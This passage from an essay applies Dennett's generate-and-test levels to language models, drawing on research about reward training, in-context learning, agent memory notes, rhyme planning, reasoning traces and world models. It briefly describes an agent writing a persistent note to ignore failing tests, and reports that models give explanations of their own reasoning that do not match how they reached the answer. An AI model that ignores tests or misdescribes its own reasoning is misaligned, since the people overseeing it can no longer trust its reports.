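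Chen and colleagues count a problem as solvable if the model succeeds at least once in 256 tries. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on about 7,500 maths problems and tested it on separate sets. Some problems that had been unsolvable before training became solvable early in training, but a larger number of others stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. Chen and colleagues explain that training typically uses only eight tries per problem. If even one of those succeeds, the model could almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 256 tries, so more practice can't improve that measure, but it can still narrow the model's answers to a few common ones. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, average success on a single try at two harder test sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success over 256 tries fell from 75.2%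 to 70.6%.

However, zero successes in 256 tries don't show that an ability was missing. A network that solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average will fail all 256 about 77% of the time. Raising that rate to one in fifty would count as a new ability on this measure, but as amplification of an existing ability on a stricter one.

Their better evidence comes from an intervention in which they updated the network only on problems where all eight tries had failed. Its success over 256 tries then rose above the base model's on difficult test sets. They then built a method that concentrates training on such problems. It matched or beat the base model at 256 tries on all four test sets, but on three of them the gain was at most 0.4 percentage points. On the fourth, the AIME 2025 competition, the score rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more of the 30 problems. This seems to show that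 reward can widen the range of problems a network solves, but it hardly shows that reward usually does so.

A network can start solving a problem on which it has never been rewarded. Selection can keep only answers the network has generated, but the same weights produce its answers to every problem, so rewarding an answer to one problem can change what the network generates for others.

#### What longer runs and later studies found

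More training has sometimes given more favourable results. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which prolonged training widened the range of synthetic reasoning problems that a network could solve, and other work in which new strategies appeared on extremely hard tasks. Length alone can't explain these results, because Chen and colleagues' later passes made things worse.

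Nguyen and colleagues try to reconcile the two sides with an experiment on images of handwritten digits. They first trained a network to classify digits from a collection in which some digits were common and others rare. Then they switched to reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for naming the digit correctly and 0 otherwise. Training on the common digits reduced the number of images the network could get right given many tries. Training on the rare digits raised that number at first, but it fell again as the network gradually forgot the common ones. The more uneven the first collection was, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

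They argue that language models behave similarly because reinforcement learning barely changes the features a network learned in pretraining. The trained network is close to the original plus a small linear correction, so it improves quickly on problems that suit the old features and slowly on the rest. On an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, the network has little to forget, so its gains show up in the total, but in ordinary maths forgetting can hide them. This explanation fits both sets of results well, although the step from ten digits to mathematical reasoning is large. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly concludes that the training changes a network's final output probabilities without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

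*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) attributes the narrowing to an intermediate stage, in which the network learns to imitate correct solutions to the same questions before reinforcement learning. Narrowing appeared after that stage, but when reinforcement learning started directly from a pretraining checkpoint, success rose both on one try and over 32 tries. However, Yue and colleagues also started their maths experiments from base models, without that stage, and still found narrowing. They also used many more tries, and 32 may be too few for a base model to catch up with the trained one.

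*Composition-RL* (2026) examines whether reward can teach a network to combine skills. Networks trained on problems made by joining two existing ones, and were then tested on problems made from three. A 4-billion-weight network averaged 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after training on the original problems alone. A 30-billion-weight network averaged 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. These gains are large, and the test problems were longer chains than any of the composed training problems. But the scores are averages over eight tries, so the networks might have solved many of the same problems before this training if given a few hundred tries.

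In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the dispute has no general answer because the result depends on what the base model can already do. If the model occasionally solves the whole problem, reward amplifies that solution. The model may instead be able to do each step separately but not combine them. If it lacks one of the steps, it needs to learn that step first. Qu tested this on synthetic tasks with three small models and found that mastering the steps did not guarantee that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine them.

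At least in these fairly small models, most of the measured effect of reward is to make existing successes more reliable. Reward also seems to produce some new successes, mostly near the edge of what the network can already generate. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that going further requires something extra, such as imitation, search, tools or a curriculum. Animal trainers also use a kind of curriculum. To teach a pigeon to turn a full circle, they reward a slight turn, then a larger one.

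Either result would leave the training process on the Skinnerian level. Dennett's Skinnerian creature only has to repeat what worked. A rat that presses a lever more often after being rewarded has learned from the reward, even if it could already press levers.

### Learning from rewards in the context

Once training ends, no score changes the weights. A deployed agent may still have a record of its actions and their results in its context, and the network can respond to that record. Researchers usually test this with a bandit problem, in which a player chooses among several buttons with different average payouts and has a limited number of presses. Pressing the best button so far earns a steady reward, but an untried button may pay more.

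Schmied and colleagues gave such problems to three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. The context listed earlier presses and their rewards, and the model wrote some reasoning before each new choice. Over 50 presses with ten buttons, the smallest model tried only 40% of the buttons on average, and the other two tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. With twenty buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%. They mostly stopped exploring after about ten presses and settled for the best button they had found. They did clearly better than random choice, so the rewards in the context had some effect.

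The smallest model also had a cruder habit, more Humean than Skinnerian, of repeating actions that were frequent in its context, however poor the reward. When the researchers filled its context with repetitions of one action, it chose that action up to 96% of the time, while the 27-billion-weight model did so only 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from pretraining, which makes sense, since the most likely continuation of a list of ninety "green"s is another "green".

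A third result is harder to explain by a lack of knowledge. The researchers asked the largest model to use a standard bandit algorithm, UCB, which adds a bonus to each button's average reward, with larger bonuses for buttons the player has rarely pressed. In 87% of cases, the model correctly worked out which button UCB favoured. But when it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. An animal whose dispositions had changed would not have this problem, because it would have no separate written conclusion to ignore.

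After reinforcement learning on bandit problems, the smallest model tried about 12 percentage points more of the buttons. A bonus for trying new buttons during training raised the share it tried from about 50% to 70%. The most effective measure was simply to make the agent try every button once at the start. The largest model then performed nearly as well as UCB, so its weakness was in exploring rather than in using the rewards it found.

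#### Repeated attempts with nothing but a number

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, report a more optimistic result on richer tasks. Without changing the model's weights, they added each attempt and its numerical reward to the context and asked the model to try again. Sometimes they asked for something different from all earlier attempts, and sometimes for the best answer it could give in light of them.

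One task was the Game of 24, where a player must make 24 from four numbers, using each once. For example, 4, 7, 8 and 8 give (7 − 8/8) × 4. Song and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 100 such problems, with 50 attempts at each. By the end, the model had solved 90% of them. With 50 independent attempts, it solved only 49%, even though the researchers used the true answer to pick out any success. Two methods in which the model wrote itself comments instead of receiving numerical feedback reached 44% and 47%.

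Seeing old attempts might help only by preventing repetition. To test this, the researchers set every reward to zero in one version, and in another they left the rewards out and only asked for new answers. Both did worse, so the rewards accounted for some of the improvement. A version that kept only the last three attempts in the context also did worse. But the rewards in this task came from GPT-4.1 itself, prompted to rate how likely each step was to lead to 24, so the model was learning from its own judgement without any new information from outside.

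Two other tasks avoid this difficulty. In ScienceWorld, a text-based game about science experiments, the rewards came from the game, and the method beat competing methods by about 20% after enough attempts. In the other task, a model tried to write the abstracts of papers that had appeared after its training data ended, and its only feedback was a score for overlap with the real abstract. Its score kept rising over 200 attempts, while scores with the other methods levelled off early. The model could not have known those abstracts, so some of the improvement must have come from the scores.

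The method was not the best in every test. One Qwen model solved 80% of a set of competition problems with it, but 83% by revising its answers in response to its own comments. The experiments also supplied some of the exploration that Gemma lacked, since half of the instructions in the main version were to try something new. But when the instructions left the choice of whether to explore to the model, it still solved 84% of the Game of 24 problems. GPT-4.1 and Gemma 2 are old models by now, so these results are better evidence that models can learn from rewards in context than of how well current models do it.

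Within a session, the process can look very much like Skinnerian trial and reward, because the model generates attempts, receives scores for them, and then makes better attempts. But the agent keeps what it learned only as a page of text. If that page is deleted, the same network starts the same problem from the beginning.

### Notes that outlast the session

Developers can get around this by letting an agent store notes. Suppose an agent's software tests fail because the database isn't running. The agent starts the database, the tests pass, and it writes "start the database before running the tests" in a file. When a new session begins, the surrounding software puts the file into the context, and the agent starts the database first. Someone who watched only its behaviour might say it had learned from its mistake.

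By Godfrey-Smith's test, the agent as a whole has learned, because it responds better to the next situation of the same kind and the improvement lasts. The network has not changed, though, so the agent's lesson works only if the software retrieves the right note and the network then acts on it. A rat that once got sick from a food avoids that food without looking anything up. Gemma's trouble with the bandit algorithm shows that a network can fail to act on the right answer even when it has been given that answer.

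An agent also has to put a lesson into words to store it in a note. This is easy for "start the database first" but hard for a skill such as judging when a proof is going wrong, which training can spread over millions of small changes in the weights. However, a person can read, correct or delete a note, and a thousand other agents can use a copy the same day, none of which is possible with a conditioned reflex. Stored notes give an agent something like the lasting lessons of a Skinnerian creature, using the Gregorian method of writing them down.

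An agent's system of notes counts as generate-and-test only if it has some way of dropping bad notes, for example by recording whether the agent did better after following each one. Writing a note doesn't test it. If the agent misdiagnoses a failure and writes "the tests are broken, ignore them", the error will come back in every later session. Song and colleagues warn that when models write feedback for themselves, mistakes in it can build up over successive attempts until performance collapses.

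### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

The computer scientists David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, think AI needs much more learning at this level. *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), a summary of a talk by Sutton published by the Canadian research institute Amii, describes their paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* as a call to move beyond "learning solely from human data". In the era they describe, systems will learn autonomously from their own interactions and observations.

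Games provide the best support for this view. One of AlphaGo's successors learned Go without any human games and beat the earlier versions. A system that only imitated people would have no obvious way to get so far past them. Yue and colleagues draw a similar lesson, although their results support scepticism. They suggest that reinforcement learning for language models has fallen short partly because it lacks good exploration and repeated interaction with an environment, and they recommend more of both.

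Reinforcement learning trains current systems on their own outputs, so they no longer learn solely from human data. In the experiments above, however, their experience was usually limited to a set of maths problems with stored answers. This is much less rich than what a rat experiences during a morning in a maze, and the systems stop learning when training ends.

The strongest reply is that a learner that can't yet do anything right gains little from experience. A beginner at Go who plays random legal moves against another beginner will win about half the time, so some of its play gets rewarded. But a network with random weights that tries to write a proof will produce gibberish, score 0 every time, and learn nothing, as in the group of four wrong answers. Training on human text gets the network to the point where some of its attempts succeed. It also teaches the network the results of other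 people's experience far more efficiently than the network could learn them by repeating that experience. Schmied and colleagues found that a small Gemma model trained to imitate records of the UCB algorithm did about as well as UCB itself, while models that learned from their own rewards still explored too little.

Nguyen and colleagues' digit experiment offers a partial answer to Silver and Sutton. A network that began reinforcement learning with random weights did not narrow as the pretrained one did, so learning from data first can get in the way of learning from reward later. But there are only ten digits, so a random guess is right about one time in ten. A network can learn from reward alone when guesses succeed that often, which they don't when the task is writing a proof or a large program.

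The reply therefore shows that human data is a good place to start, which is compatible with Silver and Sutton's wish to move beyond it. But human data does not help with anything missing from that data, such as why one company's tests keep failing or what is in a paper that came out last week. For those, an agent has to try something and see what happens, or have a good enough model of the situation to work out the answer beforehand.

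## Planning and the Popperian level

Dennett's Popperian creatures can work out what an action would lead to, so they don't always have to try it. But Dennett isn't consistent about what makes a creature Popperian. Godfrey-Smith points out that in some discussions Dennett requires only that a creature use some information from its surroundings to filter which new behaviours it tries. Fish and many other animals meet this lax condition.

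Godfrey-Smith replies that even classical conditioning meets the lax condition. Suppose a dog has learned that a buzzer comes before a shock, and now freezes whenever the buzzer sounds. Experience has filtered out walking across the room at those moments, but the dog need not have considered walking or what would happen if it did. He thinks a Popperian creature must have something inside it that assesses the consequences of possible actions, because otherwise the process loses its variation-and-selection character. People meet this strict condition, and some other mammals and birds might, but he doesn't think the case is completely clear for any of those animals.

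The strict condition fits the tower better because Dennett presents every level as a form of generate-and-test, and a filter that never assesses a candidate barely counts as a test. He seems to have moved toward this condition by 2018, when he placed one-shot food aversion below the Popperian level.

For a particular system, the strict condition comes down to three checks:

- The system represents an action it has not taken.
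- It predicts what that action would lead to.
- It drops the action because of the prediction.

Suppose a monkey sees ripe fruit beside a wasps' nest and stays on the ground. It counts as Popperian if it considered climbing, expected stings and stayed down for that reason. But a monkey with a conditioned fear of nests might also stay down, without considering anything, and an observer couldn't tell the two apart from this behavior alone. Showing both monkeys that the nest is empty could distinguish them. The one that expected stings should climb at once, while the conditioned fear would probably take longer to fade. Researchers can test language models the same way, by changing what a model predicts and checking whether its choice changes.

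A base model easily meets the lax condition. After "The rat avoided the", its training has made *trap* likely and *Tuesday* very unlikely, so the software hardly ever picks *Tuesday*. Information from human text has filtered the output, but this can happen without anything considering *Tuesday* and working out where it would lead. Any competent predictor meets the lax condition, whether or not it plans, so the interesting cases are those that might meet the strict one.

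### A rhyme chosen in advance

A network produces each token in a single pass and writes nothing down during it, so any testing of possible actions in that pass has to take place in the network's internal activity. Researchers study this activity by breaking it into "features", patterns they can label by the text that activates them. One feature might respond to the word *rabbit*.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for *rabbit* and *habit* were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features and adding one for *green* changed the ending, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) recounts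 that they also added planned words in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. The researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

The intervention changed more than the last word. After a line about the moon's gentle light, the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With *green* added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which leads naturally to the new ending.

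This is good evidence that the model had a target, but weaker evidence that it tested anything. It represented more than one possible ending, and when the researchers suppressed *rabbit*, it wrote towards *habit* instead, but in that case the researchers, rather than the model, had rejected *rabbit*. To pass the other two checks, the model would have to predict how a line ending in *habit* would turn out and reject *habit* because of that prediction. *Rabbit* may simply have been more active because it fitted both the rhyme and the mention of a carrot.

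Dennett's 1975 paper leaves some room for a more generous reading because it defines an inner environment loosely. He might accept a process in which the need to rhyme produces several candidate words and the mention of a carrot determines which one is chosen. This isn't enough for Godfrey-Smith, because a word can be chosen without anything having assessed its consequences. A more direct experiment would look for a feature that represents a bad outcome, such as a line that makes no sense, and test whether changing it makes the model switch endings.

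### How far ahead do models plan?

A model can represent a target word without planning, even in a weaker sense than Popper's. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word has two effects. The representation must cause the model to write that word later (forward planning) and to write words that lead up to it (backward planning).

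A model can represent a future word without planning for it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent *Austin* when it reaches *Texas*, and this may cause it to write *Austin* later. But it would have written *is* anyway, so it didn't choose *is* to lead to *Austin*. Researchers also can't establish planning just by decoding a future word from the network's activity, because a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 does no planning even though its output is very predictable.

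Hanna and Ameisen looked for backward planning in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, which have 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is *an* only because *accountant* follows it. The two smallest models always chose *a*, while the 14-billion-weight model got more than 80% of the *an* cases right. In a similar task with numbers, smaller models could work out the answer and still produce "there are 1 dog".

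They then showed, by changing the models' features, that the models chose one word in light of the next. When they set the features for words like *accountant* to zero, the models that had been right became less likely to write *an*. When they multiplied the features by five in cases where a model had failed, it became more likely to write *an*. The effect became much weaker when they stopped the *accountant* features from influencing other features, so a direct link from *accountant* to *an* can't explain all of it.

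Rhyming couplets gave a different result. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a new one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, not far below the largest model's normal rhyming rate of about 60%. Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the rest of the second line had prepared for the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the altered line and the original, then had the model complete each one while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the altered line hadn't made that rhyme easier to reach.

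The models mostly seemed to work out the rhyme only near the end of the second line, when they retrieved the sound from the end of the first. Occasionally a larger model prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night", but seldom a whole line.

Other studies disagree about what happens at the line break:

- ***Where's the Plan?* (2026)** used probes, simple programs that learn to read information off a network's activity. The probes predicted the second rhyme much better from the line break than from later positions in the line, and tests on smaller Qwen, Gemma and Llama models indicated that this information emerges with scale.
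- ***What's the plan?* (2026)** found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with *night* and also to the line break after the first such word. It didn't respond to the break after the second line, where no further rhyme was due. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had a similar feature for the words, but not for the break.
- **Jacopin** tested four models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion weights and found no rhyme plan at the line break.

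Jacopin's experiments show that a strong intervention can leave the rhyme unchanged. When he added a word's feature at the line break, that word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, while the rhyme six words later stayed as it was. In another experiment, he replaced the network's whole internal state at the line break with its state from a poem that rhymed differently. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention.

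This doesn't refute Anthropic's result, and he doesn't claim it does. His models were far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and he identified features by which words they promote, which could miss a plan stored in another form. Replacing the whole internal state avoids the second problem, so it is his best evidence that these small models don't plan rhymes at the line break. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B are nearly the same size. The probes show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

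Hanna and Ameisen offer a possible reason why backward planning is rare. During pretraining, a network that fails to prepare for *accountant* and predicts *a* still receives *an* from the training text, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own words and may lose reward for a bad start, so it may face more pressure to plan. This is only a hypothesis, but it would fit Dennett's tower, because learning at the Skinnerian level would help build an ability at the Popperian level.

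### When the test is written down

Reasoning traces, often shaped partly by reinforcement learning, seem to offer much better evidence of testing. For example, a model playing the Game of 24 with 4, 7, 8 and 8 might write that 8 × 4 = 32 and 32 − 8 = 24, reject this because it leaves the 7 unused, and look for another solution.

On the face of it, this passes all three checks. The model considered an answer, worked out what was wrong with it and dropped it before submitting anything. Although the trace is text that the network has already produced, it is still internal to the deployed agent, in the sense that nobody has acted on it. (An agent that sends an email halfway through its trace has stopped testing and started acting.)

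It is hard to show that the written objection caused the rejection. It could have, because every word of the trace enters the context and can affect what comes next. But a model may also fix its answer early and then generate steps that lead to it. According to a reader's comment on Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Claude did this in one of the company's examples, starting with the number a calculation should end at and then working out steps to reach it. The commenter compares this to the planned rhyme. If that description is right, the written steps could not have ruled out the answer, because it was already fixed. The ability to aim at a target looks like a step towards the Popperian level in the poem, but here it would mean that the steps justified the answer instead of testing it.

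A model's account of its own reasoning can also be wrong when the model isn't working towards an answer fixed in advance. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The model gave this explanation after answering, so it couldn't have affected the answer, whereas a trace written beforehand could.

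A model may make a correct Popperian assessment of its options and still not act on it. In Schmied and colleagues' bandit experiments, the largest Gemma model usually identified the right button but then mostly pressed a different one. Writing out its reasoning did make it explore more, however, so a reasoning trace can influence an action without determining it.

Editing the trace is one way to find out more. In the arithmetic puzzle, an experimenter could replace the sentence about the unused 7 with a false statement that the answer uses all four numbers. If the model then submitted 32 − 8, the original sentence had probably stopped it from doing so before. If the model kept searching, the result would be harder to interpret, because the original sentence might never have mattered, or the model might have detected that the new one was false, which would itself be a kind of test. The experimenter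 would have to compare many edits, including harmless ones, before drawing a conclusion.

Traces therefore seem able to meet the strict condition, but containing the words "wait, that's wrong" isn't enough to meet it. Pretraining text has many examples of people changing their minds, and a model can imitate the wording without relying on the check.

### A program that searches for the model

A developer can move the job of rejecting options from the model to a search program written around it. The program prompts the model for several possible next steps, gets an estimate of where each one leads, drops the worst and continues from the others.

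In the same puzzle, the model might propose starting with 8 × 8 = 64, which leaves 64, 4 and 7, or with 8/8 = 1, which leaves 1, 4 and 7. The program then has the model rate how promising each position is. Only the second can make 24, as (7 − 1) × 4. If the model rates both positions correctly, the program stops exploring the first.

The rule that made the system drop the step is in the code, so there is no doubt about the reason. But the developers wrote that rule. The network proposed the candidates and predicted how they would turn out, and the program rejected those with low ratings. Neither part meets the strict condition alone, but the deployed agent, which includes both, does.

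The network can do even less in a board game, where it may only suggest moves while ordinary software calculates the exact position after each move and another program scores it. This resembles Dennett's pilot in a flight simulator, who benefits from a test that other people built. We can still call the pilot Popperian, but the simulator explains much of why he avoids a particular mistake.

A chess network can learn to copy a search engine's choices without searching itself, so one can't infer from good moves alone that a system searched. One has to look at how it chose them.

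### Does the model know what would happen?

An internal test is only as good as its predictions. A creature could pass all three checks and still choose very badly if it rejected good actions because it expected the wrong results. Researchers often discuss this predictive ability in terms of "world models", which are internal representations of how some part of the world works.

A system can have a world model without using it to test actions. Godfrey-Smith puts animals that make maps in a separate category, Tolmanian creatures, named after the psychologist Edward Tolman. Honeybees probably have something like a map, because they can find their way home after disruptions that should make simpler methods of navigation fail, but this doesn't show that a bee compares two routes in its head.

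He also separates predicting events from knowing what one could cause. An animal that has seen the wind shake fruit from a tree may learn to expect fruit on windy days. Another might realise that it could shake the branch itself. He calls the second kind of animal Pearlian, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and suspects that Popperian testing may need such causal knowledge. In an experiment modelled on the wind and the fruit, two-year-old children used what they had seen to make something happen themselves, but New Caledonian crows could only repeat actions that had brought rewards.

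For a related reason, Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro doubt that language models are Popperian. They write that the reasoning abilities of recent models still seem "a long shot from having an internal model of the world", although they acknowledge that some work suggests otherwise.

Some of the evidence on that other side comes from Othello, a board game in which players place and flip tiles. Researchers trained networks only on lists of moves, and probes could recover the state of the board from the networks' activity. The Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku adds evidence that models use such representations. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering *Austin*. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered *Sacramento*.

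#### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested world models differently in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They reasoned that a network that has learned how something works should rely on that knowledge when it learns a related task from a few examples. Physicists, for instance, could use Newton's laws for more than predicting where planets would be next.

A network of 109 million weights, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each, predicted the planets' positions extremely well. Even for systems it had never seen, its *R*² was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The network was then trained further to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, it was given the true forces for 1% of the observations, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

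In a larger experiment, they trained the network on the sizes of the forces in thousands of systems and used software to find the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. For five different samples of solar systems, the software found five different formulas, all wrong. One was

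*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)),

which doesn't mention the distance or the other mass. The task itself was possible, because a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities led the software to Newton's law all five times.

#### Knowing enough of the board

The same researchers tested Othello networks with 100 small, artificial tasks. In each one, they gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 labelled examples. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that thinks in terms of boards should give those sequences the same label. If φ(*x*) is the board after the moves *x*, and *m*(*x*) is the network's answer, the two things to measure are

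Pr[*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′)] and Pr[*m*(*x*) ≠ *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′)].

The first measure is high if the network treats identical boards alike, and the second is high if it distinguishes different boards. Vafa and colleagues rescaled both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 on the first and 0.62 on the second after training to predict Othello moves. The same kind of network without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. By these measures, learning to play legal moves did not make the network rely more on the state of the board.

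Yet the network had learned something useful. When the researchers trained it to predict whether black or white had more tiles, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the network that hadn't learned to predict moves. When they trained a network to reconstruct the board, even its wrong boards often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. It had apparently kept enough of the board to predict the next move and tracked the rest less accurately.

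This criticism is more precise than saying that the networks have no world model. Dennett's inner environments don't have to be replicas, and a network that represents which moves are legal can avoid illegal ones. To choose a move because it would leave more black tiles than white, the network must also represent the tiles' colours, which next-token prediction doesn't always require. The orbit network has a similar gap. It predicts the motion of undisturbed planets very well, but planning how to move a planet would require knowledge of forces.

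These networks learned from orbits and games, whereas language models learn from text, which includes Newton's law and many accounts of what happened when somebody did something. Vafa and colleagues therefore ran a small test on three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the remaining forces. Most of the results were poor. But the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, so a model could have learned the law and failed because it didn't recognise when to use it. Such a failure would still be a weakness in a planner, but it wouldn't show that the model lacked the knowledge. The results are also weak evidence of how newer models would do.

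### Are language models Popperian?

Language models meet the lax condition for being Popperian as soon as pretraining ends, as does a dog that freezes at a buzzer. Whether they meet the strict condition depends on which part of the system we mean. Within a single pass, some networks represent several possible words and choose earlier words to suit a later one, but the rhyme and grammar experiments don't show them predicting a bad result and rejecting a word because of it.

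A deployed agent meets the strict condition whenever a check in its reasoning trace causes it to abandon an idea. This probably happens only some of the time, even with the same model, so a single example of backtracking can't show whether the model generally meets the condition. An agent with a search program meets it more reliably, because developers have written the rejection into the code. How much this helps the agent depends on whether its predictions cover the things it is meant to change, and a network can predict what comes next almost perfectly without learning about those things.

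## Tools, culture and the Gregorian level

An agent that predicts badly can sometimes borrow a better prediction. A sailor who can't calculate the tides can look them up in a table, which may keep her from running aground. Dennett based the top level of his tower on this kind of borrowing and took the main idea from Richard Gregory.

Gregory's example was a pair of scissors. Somebody once worked out that two blades on a pivot cut cloth better than a knife, and a child who picks up the scissors benefits from that solution without solving the problem again. Gregory said that a tool stores "potential intelligence", just as a raised weight stores potential energy. Scissors store a lot of it, so their user needs less "kinetic intelligence", which is what people use to work things out for themselves. Dennett adds that recognising and looking after a tool takes some intelligence, so tool use is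 both a sign of intelligence and a source of it.

Gregory counted words among these tools, and Dennett made them the most important ones. Arithmetic shows how a mind tool can improve both halves of generate-and-test. Someone who has learned to write numbers in columns can generate an answer to 17 × 24 by splitting it into 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then adding them to get 408. She can test the answer by casting out nines, which means adding up the digits of each number until one digit is left. For 17 she gets 8, for 24 she gets 6, and 8 × 6 = 48, which reduces to 3. A correct answer must also reduce to 3, as 408 does. The wrong answers 398, 418 and 308 reduce to 2, 4 and 2. The method misses some errors, such as 480, which also reduces to 3. She can use it without knowing why it works or who thought of it.

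A Gregorian creature applies a mind tool to a problem of its own and gets better options or better tests than it would have without the tool. People disagree about whether language models do this, partly because they disagree about whether the model is the user or the tool.

### Do models use tools?

The simplest view is that language models obviously reach the Gregorian level, because they use tools that other people made. A model that writes out the partial products of 17 × 24 before answering is using arithmetic notation much as a person would. A deployed agent can also write a program to do the multiplication, look up a fact with a search engine, or run a set of tests that somebody else wrote. If the tests fail and the agent changes its code, it has used someone else's tester to improve its next move.

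An agent counts as Gregorian on a given occasion only if a mind tool affects what it does. The largest Gemma model in Schmied and colleagues' bandit experiments could operate one such tool, the UCB algorithm, but mostly did not act on its answer.

In *The House of Intellect*, the historian Jacques Barzun distinguishes intelligence, which belongs to an individual and dies with her, from intellect, which is intelligence that a community has stored as signs, habits and chains of reasoning. His example is the alphabet. Inventing it took several acts of intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it, while Charlemagne, though intelligent, never did. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025) applies this distinction to language models. Shalizi, a statistician, thinks the models have learned nearly all of our formulas,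 templates and stereotypes, and that they offer access to stored intellect rather than creative intelligence.

This is close to Gregory's potential intelligence, and it describes a base model well but an agent at work less well. Potential intelligence is meant to help solve new problems, and an agent's stored formulas do this when it runs its program, reads an error message that nobody has seen before and fixes the fault.

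The harder condition to meet is that the problem must be the creature's own. Frankish argues that language models have no needs that talking could satisfy. People ask, warn and advise because they are social animals who depend on one another. A chess computer has no such motive, and the simplest way to explain its moves is to credit it with a single desire, to play chess. By the same reasoning, he credits a language model with a single desire, to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player receives text and must give a reply that would be cooperative by human standards. On this view, a model that tells someone how to treat a burn is trying to make a good move in the game, not to help with the burn.

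Frankish was writing about chatbots, and the chat game he describes has only verbal moves. An agent that edits files and reruns a test until it passes is harder to describe as playing this game, because its next step depends on whether the software works as well as on what would make a good reply. The agent's goal still came from someone else, but an accountant doing her employer's books also gets her goals from someone else. She differs from the agent in having other goals that the job serves, such as paying the rent. Dennett's levels rank creatures by how they find good moves, and for that purpose it seems enough that something determines which moves are good. If the creature must also have a stake in the outcome, current agents probably don't qualify, whatever tools they use.

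### Are models the tools?

The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks this discussion starts from the wrong premise. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that a large model is a new piece of culture, like print or the library, rather than a user of culture, and that the users are people.

Farrell and colleagues start from the human habit of learning from other people's experience. Language, writing, print and internet search each made more of that experience available. Markets, elections and bureaucracies go further by reorganising what people know into a simplified form that others can act on. In their main example, a coffee buyer doesn't have to know about a failed harvest or a port strike, because the price already reflects both. The price is useful because it leaves out nearly everything else. They think large models do for written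 culture what prices do for an economy. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is, in their description, dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

They then argue that technologies of this kind only work because their users can perceive a changing world, build and revise models of it, and invent new goals. Otherwise there would be nothing worth passing on. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not have these abilities, but they think that large models don't, and that making them bigger won't help. *AI as Social Technology*, a later restatement from the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Shalizi says that worrying about language models becoming uncontrollable makes about as much sense as having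 nightmares about card catalogues going feral.

Much of this is right about the trained network, whose fixed weights compress the results of other people's work, as scissors do. In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that the argument ignores reasoning models, which can prove theorems and solve problems he has just made up. The article's one sentence on such models says that they still regularly begin from a dialogue with a human user. Gopnik replied that the web contains patterns of reasoning as well as facts, and that a model reproduces those patterns like a child who has learned the formula for multiplication. She also asked Cowen whether he or the Berkeley library knows more; the library does, but that doesn't make it a scholar.

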